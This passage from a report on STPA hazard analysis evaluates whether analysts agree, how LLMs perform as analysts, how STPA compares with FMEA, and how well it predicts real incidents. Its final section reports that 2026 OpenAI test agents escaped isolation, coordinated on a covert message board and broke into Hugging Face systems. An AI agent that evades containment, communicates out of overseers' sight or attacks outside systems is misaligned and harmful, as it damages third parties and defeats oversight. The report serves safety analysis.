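An analyst can also examine some changes before they happen. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) does this for systems that modify themselves while running. It extends STPA to cover the types of adaptation a system can make, and looks for causes of hazards in both the part that changes and the part that manages the changes. Engineers do this analysis during design, so they don't have to repeat it at each adaptation. The retailer could similarly treat "give the agent a new tool" as a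 control action. One UCA would be that the operations team connects a tool before the analyst has added its commands to the table, and the resulting constraint would apply even to tools that don't exist yet. This works for foreseeable types of change, but a new model may differ from the old one in ways that fit none of the listed types.

A faster STPA would not reveal that the supervisor has stopped reading. If the analyst repeated it every week from the same documents, the diagram and the UCAs would stay the same. To discover the change, the analyst would have to watch, question or test her, and the indicator already provides that check without a new analysis.

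### Maintaining the records with language models

Software could further reduce the work of updating an analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free programming library for this purpose. They note that even a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios, which take a lot of work to maintain in a word processor or spreadsheet. Their library stores each loss, hazard, UCA and scenario as a program object with explicit links to the others. Engineers can link a safety responsibility to the code that carries it out and use version control to record every edit. Before changing that code, they can look up which hazards depend on it.

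The library also uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write UCAs and loss scenarios and to suggest links. People supply the losses, hazards and control structure, so the model starts from a diagram that may already be out of date.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues had the model write 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios for the aircraft brake example in the STPA handbook. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the UCAs correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the scenarios correct and useful, which is hard to accept. The list of hazards given to the model included some from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. In one, a satellite fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, although the paper defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not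 pertain to the system or its environment.

The test of links is more encouraging. The model judged 75 pairs of hazards and losses, and the published scores imply that it agreed with the handbook on 66. In the other nine it proposed a link that the handbook lacks, and it missed none of the handbook's links. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that some of the nine belong in the handbook. For someone updating an analysis, extra links are better than missing ones, because an extra link leads to a needless check while a missing link could hide an affected hazard. But links between hazards and losses are among the least likely to change when a supplier ships a new model. The retailer would need reliable links from the agent's commands to the scenarios and safeguards, which this experiment did not test.

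Raeisdanaei and colleagues also did not test updating. They say they assumed a static analysis, and they leave tools that read live logs and revise the records to future work. A suitable test would be to change the brake's design and check whether engineers could use the library to find every unsafe control action that the change affected.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* comes closer, because it can compare two analyses and list the differences. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the system's description, so a reviewer can detect later edits. But if the supplier changes the agent's model and nobody edits the description, the fingerprint stays the same. The comparison is also informative only if the same language model wrote both analyses. In tests on three conventional systems, the average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 to 183 depending on the language model used.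 If the retailer switched to a newer model for its analysis when the supplier updated the agent, the retailer could not tell which new UCAs were due to the agent.

### Which changes a record of assumptions can catch

A record of assumptions is most reliable for changes that somebody has to make deliberately. New tools, new permissions and formal delegations leave entries in a log, which the retailer can automatically compare with the control structure. The team can see a model update if the supplier announces it, but can see its effects only in the kinds of cases it tests. Testing reveals weakened controls, provided that the tester has not become lax as well. If the auditor starts planting the same ten refunds every week, the supervisor will learn to recognise them, and the indicator will stay normal even if the supervisor checks other refunds less carefully.

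The team can use the record to detect a changed assumption only if someone thought to write that assumption down. The retailer's team probably never wrote that customers compose their own messages, because there seemed to be no alternative when they drew the diagram. If customers begin to use their own LLM agents, which file claims by the hundred and reword each one until the refund agent accepts it, the team will get no warning, because no assumption on the list has failed.

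## Whether different analysts reach the same results

The retailer's team never wrote down that customers compose their own messages, but another team might have. Much of an STPA depends on what the analysts happen to think of, from the losses to the causes of each unsafe control action (UCA). If two competent analysts would produce very different results, an analyst working alone has probably missed something.

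### Three kinds of agreement

Researchers who test such methods use three measures. Inter-rater reliability is how closely two people's results match when they analyse the same system. Intra-rater reliability is how closely one person's results match when that person repeats the analysis some weeks later. Validity is how closely the results match a standard, usually an analysis by experts.

None of these establishes coverage. Suppose two analysts of the refund system both leave out the model supplier. They may still give the same answers to the same 20 questions, and each may repeat those answers a month later. If the expert who wrote the standard also forgot the supplier, both analysts get perfect scores for validity.

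Disagreement can help coverage, because two analysts who notice different dangers find more between them than two who notice the same ones. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared participants' risk assessments with a standard. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results did much better. Some of the apparent errors were "false alarms", risks that participants named but the standard lacked. An expert review suggested that these may be credible risks. If so, the comparison counted valid findings as errors.

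The scores also depend on the formula, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. Suppose one analyst finds 40 UCAs in the refund system and a second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The first analyst has found 80 percent of the second's UCAs, the second has found 60 percent of the first's, and 52 percent of the 46 different UCAs are on both lists.

Several of the studies use signal detection theory, which treats one list as a prediction of the other. The 24 shared UCAs are hits (H), the 16 that only the first analyst lists are false alarms (FA), and the six that only the second lists are misses (M). Possible UCAs that neither lists are correct rejections (CR). The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four:

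MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. If there are 100 possible UCAs, 54 are correct rejections and the score is 0.53. If there are 1,000, the score rises to 0.68, even though the analysts' results are the same. STPA has no fixed list of possible UCAs, so the researcher has to decide what to count as a possible UCA.

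### Tests with human analysts

The most direct test of STPA is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which compared it with two methods that model a system as a network, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, which Dallat and Salmon tested. Participants applied the methods twice, and the researchers measured validity and stability over time. Participants found the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had weak to moderate scores, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

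This did not test agreement between analysts, but low stability suggests that agreement would be low too, since someone who can't reproduce their own results is unlikely to reproduce a colleague's. The larger number of risks is weak evidence of better coverage, because some of them may be wrong.

STPA did better in a smaller comparison by McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. Four analysts each applied a different method to an invented workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark. The STPA analyst had the highest hit rate and correlation with the benchmark. But only one analyst used each method, so the STPA result may reflect that analyst's skill rather than the method.

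Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) tested agreement between analysts using CAST, STPA's counterpart for investigating accidents. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* compared CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method that starts from a network of tasks. Thirty safety and human factors specialists analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. Each spent an hour on each method and repeated this four weeks later, for a total of 180 hours.

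| Method | Same analyst four weeks later (mean MCC, 30 people) | Different analysts (median MCC, 10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

CAST had significantly higher agreement between analysts than the other two methods. But the median hit rate between CAST analysts was 0.57, and Hulme and colleagues consider a hit rate acceptable only above 0.80.

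The study's 360 comparisons provide less evidence than they seem to. Ninety compare people with themselves, and the other 270 come from only 45 pairs of people, drawn from ten experienced participants. The researchers compared each pair in both directions for each of the three methods, but the correlation should be the same in both directions. The researchers call all 30 participants experts, but before the training only two rated their own knowledge of CAST as medium or high.

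The participants also had a lot of help. For CAST, they received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms and a list of 17 factors that contributed to the crash. They had to match each factor to a mechanism and then classify the failure. Hulme and colleagues acknowledge that scores would have been lower if participants had drawn the structure themselves, and suggest that having it may help explain CAST's lead. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from the shared diagram.

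The analysts in a second comparison apparently had no such common diagram. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing studies of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that sank in 2014. Two used AcciMap and two used STAMP, the accident model behind STPA and CAST. The causes identified overlapped by 65 percent between the two STAMP studies and by 38 percent between the two AcciMap studies. This supports the idea that a more structured method produces more agreement, but each percentage comes from a single pair of studies. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent. Filho and colleagues call this a measure of validity, although it compares the methods with each other rather than with a standard. In an earlier paper on the same comparison, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) found that each study's recommendations reflected what the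 analyst knew and focused on.

Analysts' agreement with experts is no better established. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme and colleagues compared CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet analyses with an expert analysis. All three methods had moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

### What carries over to STPA

CAST and STPA use the same kind of diagram, so analysts using STPA probably also disagree about where a cause belongs in it. They may disagree more about the upper levels of the diagram. Hulme and colleagues describe a healthcare study in which three teams using AcciMap agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about organizational factors. If the same holds for STPA, analysts studying an AI company would disagree most about its managers and regulators.

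The scores themselves don't apply to STPA. An accident investigator knows what went wrong, and in the Uber study the participants even had a list of causes. A comparable task for the refund system would be to give two people the statement "the supervisor's screen does not show whether refunds are owed" and ask which feedback path it concerns. In an STPA, they would have to think of the defect themselves, which gives them much more room to differ.

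STPA's four questions could raise agreement by giving every analyst the same prompts for each command. Training could also raise it, since practitioners usually have more than the participants, who learned three methods in about six hours. But none of these researchers measured agreement between people who each carried out a whole STPA, so it is unclear how much either helps.

### Language models as analysts

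Software can repeat an analysis with much less effort than people can. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to look for UCAs in a car's emergency brake and in a system that manages electricity demand, then compared its answers with published analyses by human experts.

When Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the whole analysis at once, it found some new UCAs but missed some of the published ones. It found all the published UCAs, and others, when they prompted it one step at a time. The results were best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT is inadequate on its own but may outperform human experts if people use it carefully.

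The published analyses were not hard to improve on. The car analysis lists only four UCAs for the braking command, one of which doesn't specify when giving no command would cause a hazard. In the best arrangement, the experts also contributed their own knowledge, so not all of the improvement came from ChatGPT. The wording of the question affected the results too. Across 38 control actions in the electricity system, a prompt that listed the parts of a UCA raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question, but it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per action than a general-purpose prompt. The choice of prompt might therefore depend on whether the user wants broad coverage or few errors.

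*Who Analyses the Analyser?* directly measures agreement, though between models rather than people. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each analysed the STPA tool itself, and the tool's developers counted how many items on the longer list had a match on the shorter one. Of the UCAs, 22 percent matched when two items had to share enough of the same words, and 75 percent matched when a separate language model compared their meaning. The developers treat these figures as lower and upper bounds.

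Repeating the analysis with the same model gave steadier results. On three conventional systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of UCAs in each of three runs. DeepSeek V3's counts for a drone's landing system varied much more, averaging 96 with a standard deviation of about 23. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and no safety engineers independently scored the analyses.

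The model can't skip any of the four types of unsafe control action, because the tool's software creates a row for each type of every listed command and the model has to fill it in. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled all 156 rows with unsafe control actions and marked none "not applicable", so it reported a dangerous duration for every one of the 39 commands. But a one-off command, such as overriding a check on exports, has no duration, so some of those 39 entries are probably forced.

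The opposite error happened with DeepSeek V3. Eight of its answers were cut off, and the software recorded those rows as "not applicable". Readers can identify these rows from the log, but someone who reads only the table might think that the model's analysis had ruled these dangers out. Complete rows can also be wrong, as GPT-4o's errors in the test by Raeisdanaei and colleagues showed.

### Where the differences arise

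Two analysts can reach different results at any step. The examples in this table are invented, and the percentages are for the two OpenAI models in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*.

| Step | How two analysts of the refund system might differ | Match by wording | Match by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Only one lists the exposure of customers' data | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | Only one treats a late refund as a hazard | 20% | 71% |
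| System boundary | Only one includes the model supplier | No figure | No figure |
| Control structure | One draws the operations team as one controller, the other as two engineers | 75% (controllers only) | 79% (controllers only) |
| UCAs | Only one asks what happens if no staff are free when the supervisor suspends the agent | 22% | 75% |
| Safety constraints | One allows ten minutes to suspend the agent, the other an hour | 16% | 58% |
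| Loss scenarios | One examines the supervisor's screen, the other her workload | No figure | No figure |

Controllers match well by both wording and meaning, partly because a name like "export gate" is hard to reword. Losses match poorly by wording but well by meaning, so most of the disagreement about them seems to be about phrasing. Constraints match least by both measures, perhaps because each depends on every earlier step.

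These two models come from the same company, and in one run each produced 48 rows. Models from different companies differ far more. Given the same description of the tool, GPT-4o produced 48 rows and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. Even if every GPT-4o row had a match, agreement could not exceed 48/248, or 19 percent.

That gap arises when the models list commands, before anyone looks for UCAs. The software creates four rows for each command, so GPT-4o's 48 rows came from 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4's 248 rows came from 62. The same is true of the conventional systems, where averages of 45 to 183 UCAs correspond to about 11 to 46 commands per system. The counts measure how finely each model divided the control structure, and they include rows that the model marked "not applicable".

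The results also depend on how the system is described. The developers wrote three descriptions of their tool with the same components but different amounts of detail. The shortest led to 60 rows (15 commands), the middle one to 48 rows (12 commands) and the longest to 80 rows (20 commands). For a human analyst, the equivalent would be reading a one-page summary of the refund system instead of its manual.

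A longer list may not include everything on a shorter one. Four models listed between seven and 13 losses for a car's emergency brake. The model that listed seven was the only one to include the loss of data, for example through a cyberattack. An analyst who kept only the longest list would have had no loss to link to that attack.

Early differences spread to the later steps. If only one of two analysts includes the supplier in the control structure, their tables differ by four questions and by every scenario and constraint that follows from the answers. If they draw the same structure and one overlooks a UCA, their results differ only in that UCA and what follows from it. Checking whether analysts agree is therefore most useful while they are still choosing losses and drawing the structure. Human studies have measured agreement least at these steps, since the Uber participants were given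 the structure.

Evidence about loss scenarios is scarce because the tool does not generate them, Qi and colleagues stopped at UCAs, and Thomas gives no figures on how far analysts using his scenario method agree. The closest human evidence comes from the second stage of the CAST exercise, in which participants classified each factor by type of control or feedback failure. When the same people repeated the exercise, their hit rate was 0.66 for placing a factor in the structure but only 0.43 for classifying it. People may therefore be less consistent in explaining a failure than in locating it.

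### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two analysts' lists can suggest how much they both missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch has marks.

In the invented example, the first analyst found 40 UCAs, the second found 30, and 24 were on both lists. The second analyst therefore found 24 of the first's 40, or 60 percent. If the second analyst found 60 percent of all the UCAs in the system, the 30 on the second list are 60 percent of the total:

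Estimated total = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the analysts found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different UCAs, so about four of the estimated 50 remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the analysts worked independently, that every UCA was equally easy to find, and that nobody made a mistake in matching the lists.

A shared control structure breaks the first assumption. Suppose both analysts worked from a diagram that omits the model supplier and the command to change a customer's account, and that these account for ten more UCAs, bringing the system's total to 60. The analysts could find only the 50 UCAs the diagram covers, so their lists still give an estimate of 50. That estimate implies that they missed four UCAs, when they actually missed 14.

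If the two analysts had drawn their own structures and independently found 40 and 30 of the 60, they would have had about 20 in common, giving the correct estimate of (40 × 30) / 20 = 60. Because they shared a diagram, they looked in the same places and had 24 in common. This lowered the estimate to 50 and made it seem that little was left to find.

Differences in how hard UCAs are to find have a similar effect. A system might have 18 obvious UCAs, which both analysts find, and 44 harder ones, of which the first analyst finds 22 and the second 12. By chance, about six of the harder ones will be on both lists. The lists again contain 40 and 30 UCAs with 24 in common, so the estimate is again 50, but the system has 62 and both analysts have missed 16.

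Matching can make the estimate too high or too low. When matched by wording, the two OpenAI models' lists had a 22 percent match rate. At that rate, nine of the 40 UCAs on the longer list would have a match, and the estimated total would be 133, with 72 unfound. At the 75 percent rate from matching by meaning, 30 would have a match, and the estimated total would be 40, with none unfound. Someone who knows the system has to decide which UCAs are the same, and should do so before anyone calculates the total.

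The retailer could make the estimate more useful by having the two analysts choose losses and draw control structures separately, then compare them before looking for UCAs. It should also choose analysts with different knowledge, such as a payments specialist and someone who manages suppliers. Two members of the operations team, even working separately, might both leave out the supplier because neither has dealt with it.

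## How STPA compares with other methods and with known accidents

Another way to look for gaps in an analysis is to apply a different method to the same system. Leveson and Thomas say in their handbook that in every evaluation of STPA against older methods, such as fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. If this superset claim holds, an engineer who has done an STPA would find no new scenarios by adding one of the older methods. A single scenario that an older method finds and STPA misses would refute the claim for that system.

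The handbook names no study to support its claim, though a footnote refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises some published comparisons. In one, STPA found every cause listed in the earlier analysis of a cargo spacecraft, plus others in the spacecraft's software and system design. In another, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans.

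Leveson is a co-author of both studies. Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who had compared STPA with methods like FMEA had also presented STPA or helped develop it. Developers may well be right about their own method, but in such studies they also decide when two scenarios count as the same. If they read the official analysis first, they can easily include everything from it in their own.

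Thomas (2020) compares STPA with three older methods on a cooling system that has two pumps and a digital controller. He notes in his slides that he selected the STPA results to show key differences between the methods. That is sensible for teaching, but it shows little about what STPA misses. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so neither this comparison nor his 2024 evaluation of STPA for US aviation is independent.

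Some reviewers outside MIT also favour STPA. In a review of methods for nuclear control systems, Teikari reports that in some systems STPA found faults that traditional methods had ignored. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis. These conclusions support the view that STPA finds things other methods miss, but they do not imply that it finds everything those methods find.

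### Students using three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group applied fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA to three different systems, one method per system: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and the collision warning system TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know what the researchers expected to find. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

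| Average per analysis | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant, but they come from only nine group reports, one for each method on each system. The differences also don't test the superset claim. The three figures in the top row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", add up to 100 percent, so each is a method's share of a pooled count. If the groups reported 100 requirements in all, 44 came from STPA and 23 from fault trees, but the 44 might include all of the 23 or none of them.

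The results by type of requirement are slightly more informative. The researchers sorted the requirements into types such as missing input and missing feedback, partly using Leveson's list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Even so, the STPA groups missed on average three in ten of the types the experiment counted. The scores do not show whether another group found the missed types in the same system.

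The students were independent of STPA's authors, and there was no accident for them to find. The researchers were less independent, because their group included a developer of STPA software and they did the counting and sorting themselves.

### Hazards that only FMEA found

Sulaman and colleagues compared, item by item, what STPA and FMEA found in a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had analysed the system with STPA in an earlier study. A colleague then applied FMEA, which examines how each component could fail, using the same documents but without looking at the earlier results. Neither analyst had helped to develop STPA, and there was no known accident to find. The STPA analyst matched the items on the two lists, and the FMEA analyst checked the matches and added one.

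The STPA identified 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no counterpart in the STPA, and 11 of the STPA hazards had none in the FMEA. A summary diagram in the paper gives nine instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA. Taken at face value, the eight unmatched FMEA hazards refute the superset claim for this system. The paper appeared three months before the handbook.

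However, the number depends on what counts as a match. Sulaman and colleagues matched hazards with hazards, while the handbook's claim is about causal scenarios. Some of the eight resemble causes that the STPA analyst listed under other hazards.

| Hazard found only by FMEA | Closest entry anywhere in the STPA | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's sensors send wrong signals | Sensors send incorrect values | Close |
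| The radar or camera gives wrong readings | The camera, radar or motion sensors malfunction | Close |
| The brake controller fails to operate the brakes | The brake signal is missing because parts of the controller have failed | Close |
| The switch from automatic to manual braking fails | The connection between pedal and brakes is broken | Partial |
| The switch from manual to automatic braking fails | The command to apply the brakes is missing | Partial |
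| The operating system performs badly | Signals arrive late | Partial |
| The engine ignition does not activate | None | None |
| An attacker poses as a measuring device | None | None |

A generous reader could therefore reduce the eight to two, of which the attacker is the clearer omission. The handbook tells analysts to ask how an adversary could cause each flaw, so a better STPA would plausibly have found the attacker. The omission still counts against the superset claim, because that claim is about what analysts did find, and an FMEA analyst could equally say that a better FMEA would have found more.

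The STPA list also has strengths. Three of the 11 hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking when it doesn't need to. STPA leads analysts to this danger by having them ask when giving a command would be unsafe, whereas an analyst who asks how the brakes could fail may think only of a car that doesn't stop. Sulaman and colleagues also found that STPA gave more detailed causes. But they classified no hazard on either list as human error, although the driver can respond to the warning and intervene in the braking. They suggest that the system involves too little human input for such hazards to appear.

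The comparison also reflects a difference in the analysts' experience. The one who used FMEA had about 20 years in industry, while the one who used STPA had at most five years in the field. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complemented each other, which fits their results better than the idea that one method finds everything the other does.

Neither study supports the handbook's claim that STPA was much less costly than traditional methods. Sulaman and colleagues estimated that their two analyses took about the same time. In the Stuttgart study, STPA yielded about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA but took 23 percent longer, so it produced only about 10 percent more requirements per minute. The students were beginners, though, and the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more with a longer session.

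### Why finding more does not mean finding everything

Even if STPA always found everything other methods found, it could still miss something they also miss. If the retailer's team based both a fault tree analysis and an STPA on the two losses the managers listed, the STPA might produce three times as many scenarios, but neither would look for ways that strangers could learn a customer's address.

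The overlap between lists gives a rough idea of what both methods missed, using the same calculation as for two analysts. In Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, the FMEA list shrinks to 19 hazards if those that match the same STPA hazard count as one. Eleven of the 19 are also on the STPA list, so the estimated total is:

(22 × 19) / 11 = 38

Together the methods found 30 different hazards. An estimated eight more were missed by both, so STPA's 22 would be 58 percent of the total. With the generous matching, the FMEA list shrinks to 15 hazards, 13 of which STPA also found. The estimated total falls to about 25, and STPA would have found nearly nine in ten. As before, the estimated total tends to be too low when the methods share a description of the system, and too high when they look for different kinds of problem.

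Defenders of STPA can reply that no method can demonstrate completeness, because nobody has a full list of the ways a new system could cause harm to check an analysis against. On this view, the fair test is whether STPA does better than the alternatives. This is a good argument for choosing STPA, since an engineer with time for only one analysis needs to know which method finds the most problems. On the evidence so far, STPA is a reasonable choice for systems with a lot of software.

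But the reply gives up the coverage claim, because it justifies using STPA without giving any reason to believe that the resulting list is complete. It also suggests that an engineer with more time should add a second method, since FMEA contributed something in the one comparison that matched individual hazards. Some practitioners claim more for STPA. Google's slides for SREcon (2025), a software reliability conference, describe its output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

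### Accidents the analysts did not know about

A past accident gives researchers a scenario that a complete analysis must include, even if no analyst thought of it. Comparing methods only with each other does not provide such a scenario. Analysts who do not know about the accident cannot steer towards its cause. Leveson and Thomas say that in some cases where analysts had not been told of an accident, only STPA found its cause. They do not identify the accidents or the analysts, or say who decided that a scenario matched.

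The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, reportedly ran such a trial on a nuclear plant design, with analysts who did not know about an actual event there. This is a better test than the student experiment or the FMEA comparison because the results can be checked against a real event. If only STPA found the event's causes, that would be good evidence that it can find causes other methods overlook. But a method that finds the causes of only half of all accidents would still pass a test with one accident half the time.

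EPRI-sponsored research compared six approaches and found that no single one was sufficient, according to a presentation recorded by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The four main approaches were event trees, STPA and two forms of FMEA, and the presenters said that analysts had to combine several. This doesn't necessarily mean that STPA missed scenarios, because the research concerned probabilistic risk assessment, which needs estimates of likelihood that STPA doesn't produce.

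The five-month Google pilot that Mylius cites is a second possible test against real events. Its two engineers reportedly found defects behind at least four major incidents. The pilot is more independent than a study by Leveson or Thomas because the engineers did not develop the method. But its value as a test depends on whether the incidents had already happened, whether the engineers knew about them, and who connected the defects to the incidents.

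How much this result shows also depends on how many incidents the engineers could have found. If there were only four, they found them all, but a method that finds the causes of half of all incidents would do that by chance one time in 16. If the systems had 20 major incidents, the engineers found a fifth of them.

Google has published more detail about one outage in 2021. An article by its engineers for the computing association USENIX describes software that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service regularly uses less than its quota. For one critical service, the software received a usage figure that was too low, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage.

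The article shows how engineers used STPA to find this danger. The unsafe control action is that the software reduces a quota below what the service needs. One of the four broad scenarios for this action is that the software receives wrong feedback. When the engineers examined that feedback, they noticed that the calculation of current usage was complicated and could produce too low a figure.

Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company has used STPA to analyse several outages that involved missing or incorrect feedback to people. These analyses illustrate the method clearly, but the article does not present them as blind tests. The engineers already knew that something had gone wrong, which makes the cause easier to find.

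The USENIX article also reports that Google's analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they led to outages, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes another Google analysis, of a programme that selects training materials about generative AI, which took about 50 hours in total. The hundreds of scenarios are stronger evidence of usefulness than a reconstructed outage, because Google could fix the problems in advance. But the USENIX article does not compare these scenarios with the outages that still occurred in the analysed systems, so readers cannot tell what share the analyses missed.

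The 2021 outage also shows why a blind test needs a strict rule for what counts as a match. Because Thomas's four classes of scenario are exhaustive, an analyst who fills in the template for the quota software will always write "the software receives wrong feedback", even without knowing how the software calculates usage. If the judges count that sentence as a match, STPA will pass the test for any accident that an unsafe control action in the table covers. A fair judge would require the analyst to name the usage calculation, and perhaps also the warning that nobody received.

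## Comparing STPA analyses of LLM agents with observed agent failures

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Two STPAs of LLM agents inside AI companies were already public, so their findings can be checked against these failures. Neither analysis compares its own results with real incidents, though in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius writes that reported incidents can validate or challenge the causes an STPA identifies. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their findings occur in practice, which would take operational data they did not have.

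### What a sound test would need

The comparison requires analyses published before the analysts could have known about the incidents. Both papers meet this requirement. Mylius's paper is dated September 2025, and Carlucci and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2026. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, before the second paper appeared, but Anthropic did not find it until July.

The comparison also requires the complete analysis to be published. Mylius numbers his control actions up to at least 24 but publishes results for only four of them. If an incident matches none of those results, readers cannot tell whether he missed the danger or left it out of the paper.

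Someone other than the analysts then needs to choose the incidents by a rule, such as taking every entry in a public register between two dates that involves the kind of system analysed. Otherwise a supporter can pick incidents that fit the analysis. The rule must also define what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry in a public incident monitor, but it covers what Anthropic counts as three incidents across six test runs. An analyst who had predicted their common cause could therefore claim one, three or six successes.

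An incident register contains only failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Scorers should judge each incident separately on the hazard, the UCA and the loss scenario. Suppose the retailer files its STPA away in March, and in June the refund agent pays customers whose banks have already reversed the original payment. The hazard matches because the system has paid out money the retailer does not owe, and the UCA matches because the table includes issuing such refunds. But no scenario mentions bank reversals, so nothing in the analysis would have led an engineer to check for them. Reporting only that the STPA had predicted the incident would hide the missing scenario. Scorers could avoid this by counting a scenario as a match only if removing the cause it describes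 would have prevented the incident or ended it sooner.

At least two people who had no part in the analysis should do the scoring, and they should report how often they agree. They also need an account of each incident by someone who doesn't know what the STPA predicted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Without these facts, scorers can't judge most loss scenarios. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

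The scorers should also count the predicted failures that nobody has seen, because otherwise analysts could raise their score by writing a longer list. These predictions may still be valid, since STPA deliberately covers worst cases, some of which are rare, and companies keep many incidents private. The count is most useful for comparing two lists, such as one from an STPA and one from a workshop of equally experienced people.

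### Why a match at hazard level is nearly free

One of Carlucci and colleagues' eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy. This is true of almost any incident in which an agent does harm, since adequate safeguards would have prevented the harm.

If each of eight hazards fits 30 percent of all conceivable incidents, independently of the others, the chance that none fits a given incident is 0.7^8, or about 6 percent. At least one hazard on the list would then fit about 94 percent of incidents, even if the list's writer knew nothing about AI agents.

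A long list of scenarios has the same effect. Carlucci and colleagues started from about 250 loss scenarios. If each fitted only 1 percent of incidents, independently of the others, at least one would fit about 92 percent of incidents (1 − 0.99^250). Real scenarios overlap, which lowers the figure, but a single match out of 250 is still weak evidence that the analysis foresaw the incident.

Matching an incident to a UCA also reveals little, because the four types are exhaustive and any misuse of a listed command must fit one of them. Carlucci and colleagues' table includes both a safety team that fails to stop a dangerous agent and one that stops a normally working agent, so a scorer could find an entry for either mistake. A more informative test is whether the table includes the command at all, and whether the analysts described the context in which it became unsafe.

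Researchers could measure how well an STPA analysis predicts agent failures by having scorers compare it with a mix of real and invented incidents. If scorers found a match for 90 percent of the real incidents and 85 percent of the invented ones, the analysis would have predicted very little.

### Four incidents during security tests

OpenAI's incident began in tests of how well its models can attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company ran the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on isolating them. The agents found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board. They then reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found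 that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The controllers who could have prevented this were OpenAI's incident responders. An alert on June 27 led them to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the shared service broke down, and responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and added restrictions, and the tests resumed on July 7. The next day the agents had a new message board. After another alert, responders began stopping the tests on July 19, which was 22 days after the first alert. A day later they connected their agents with the Hugging Face breach.

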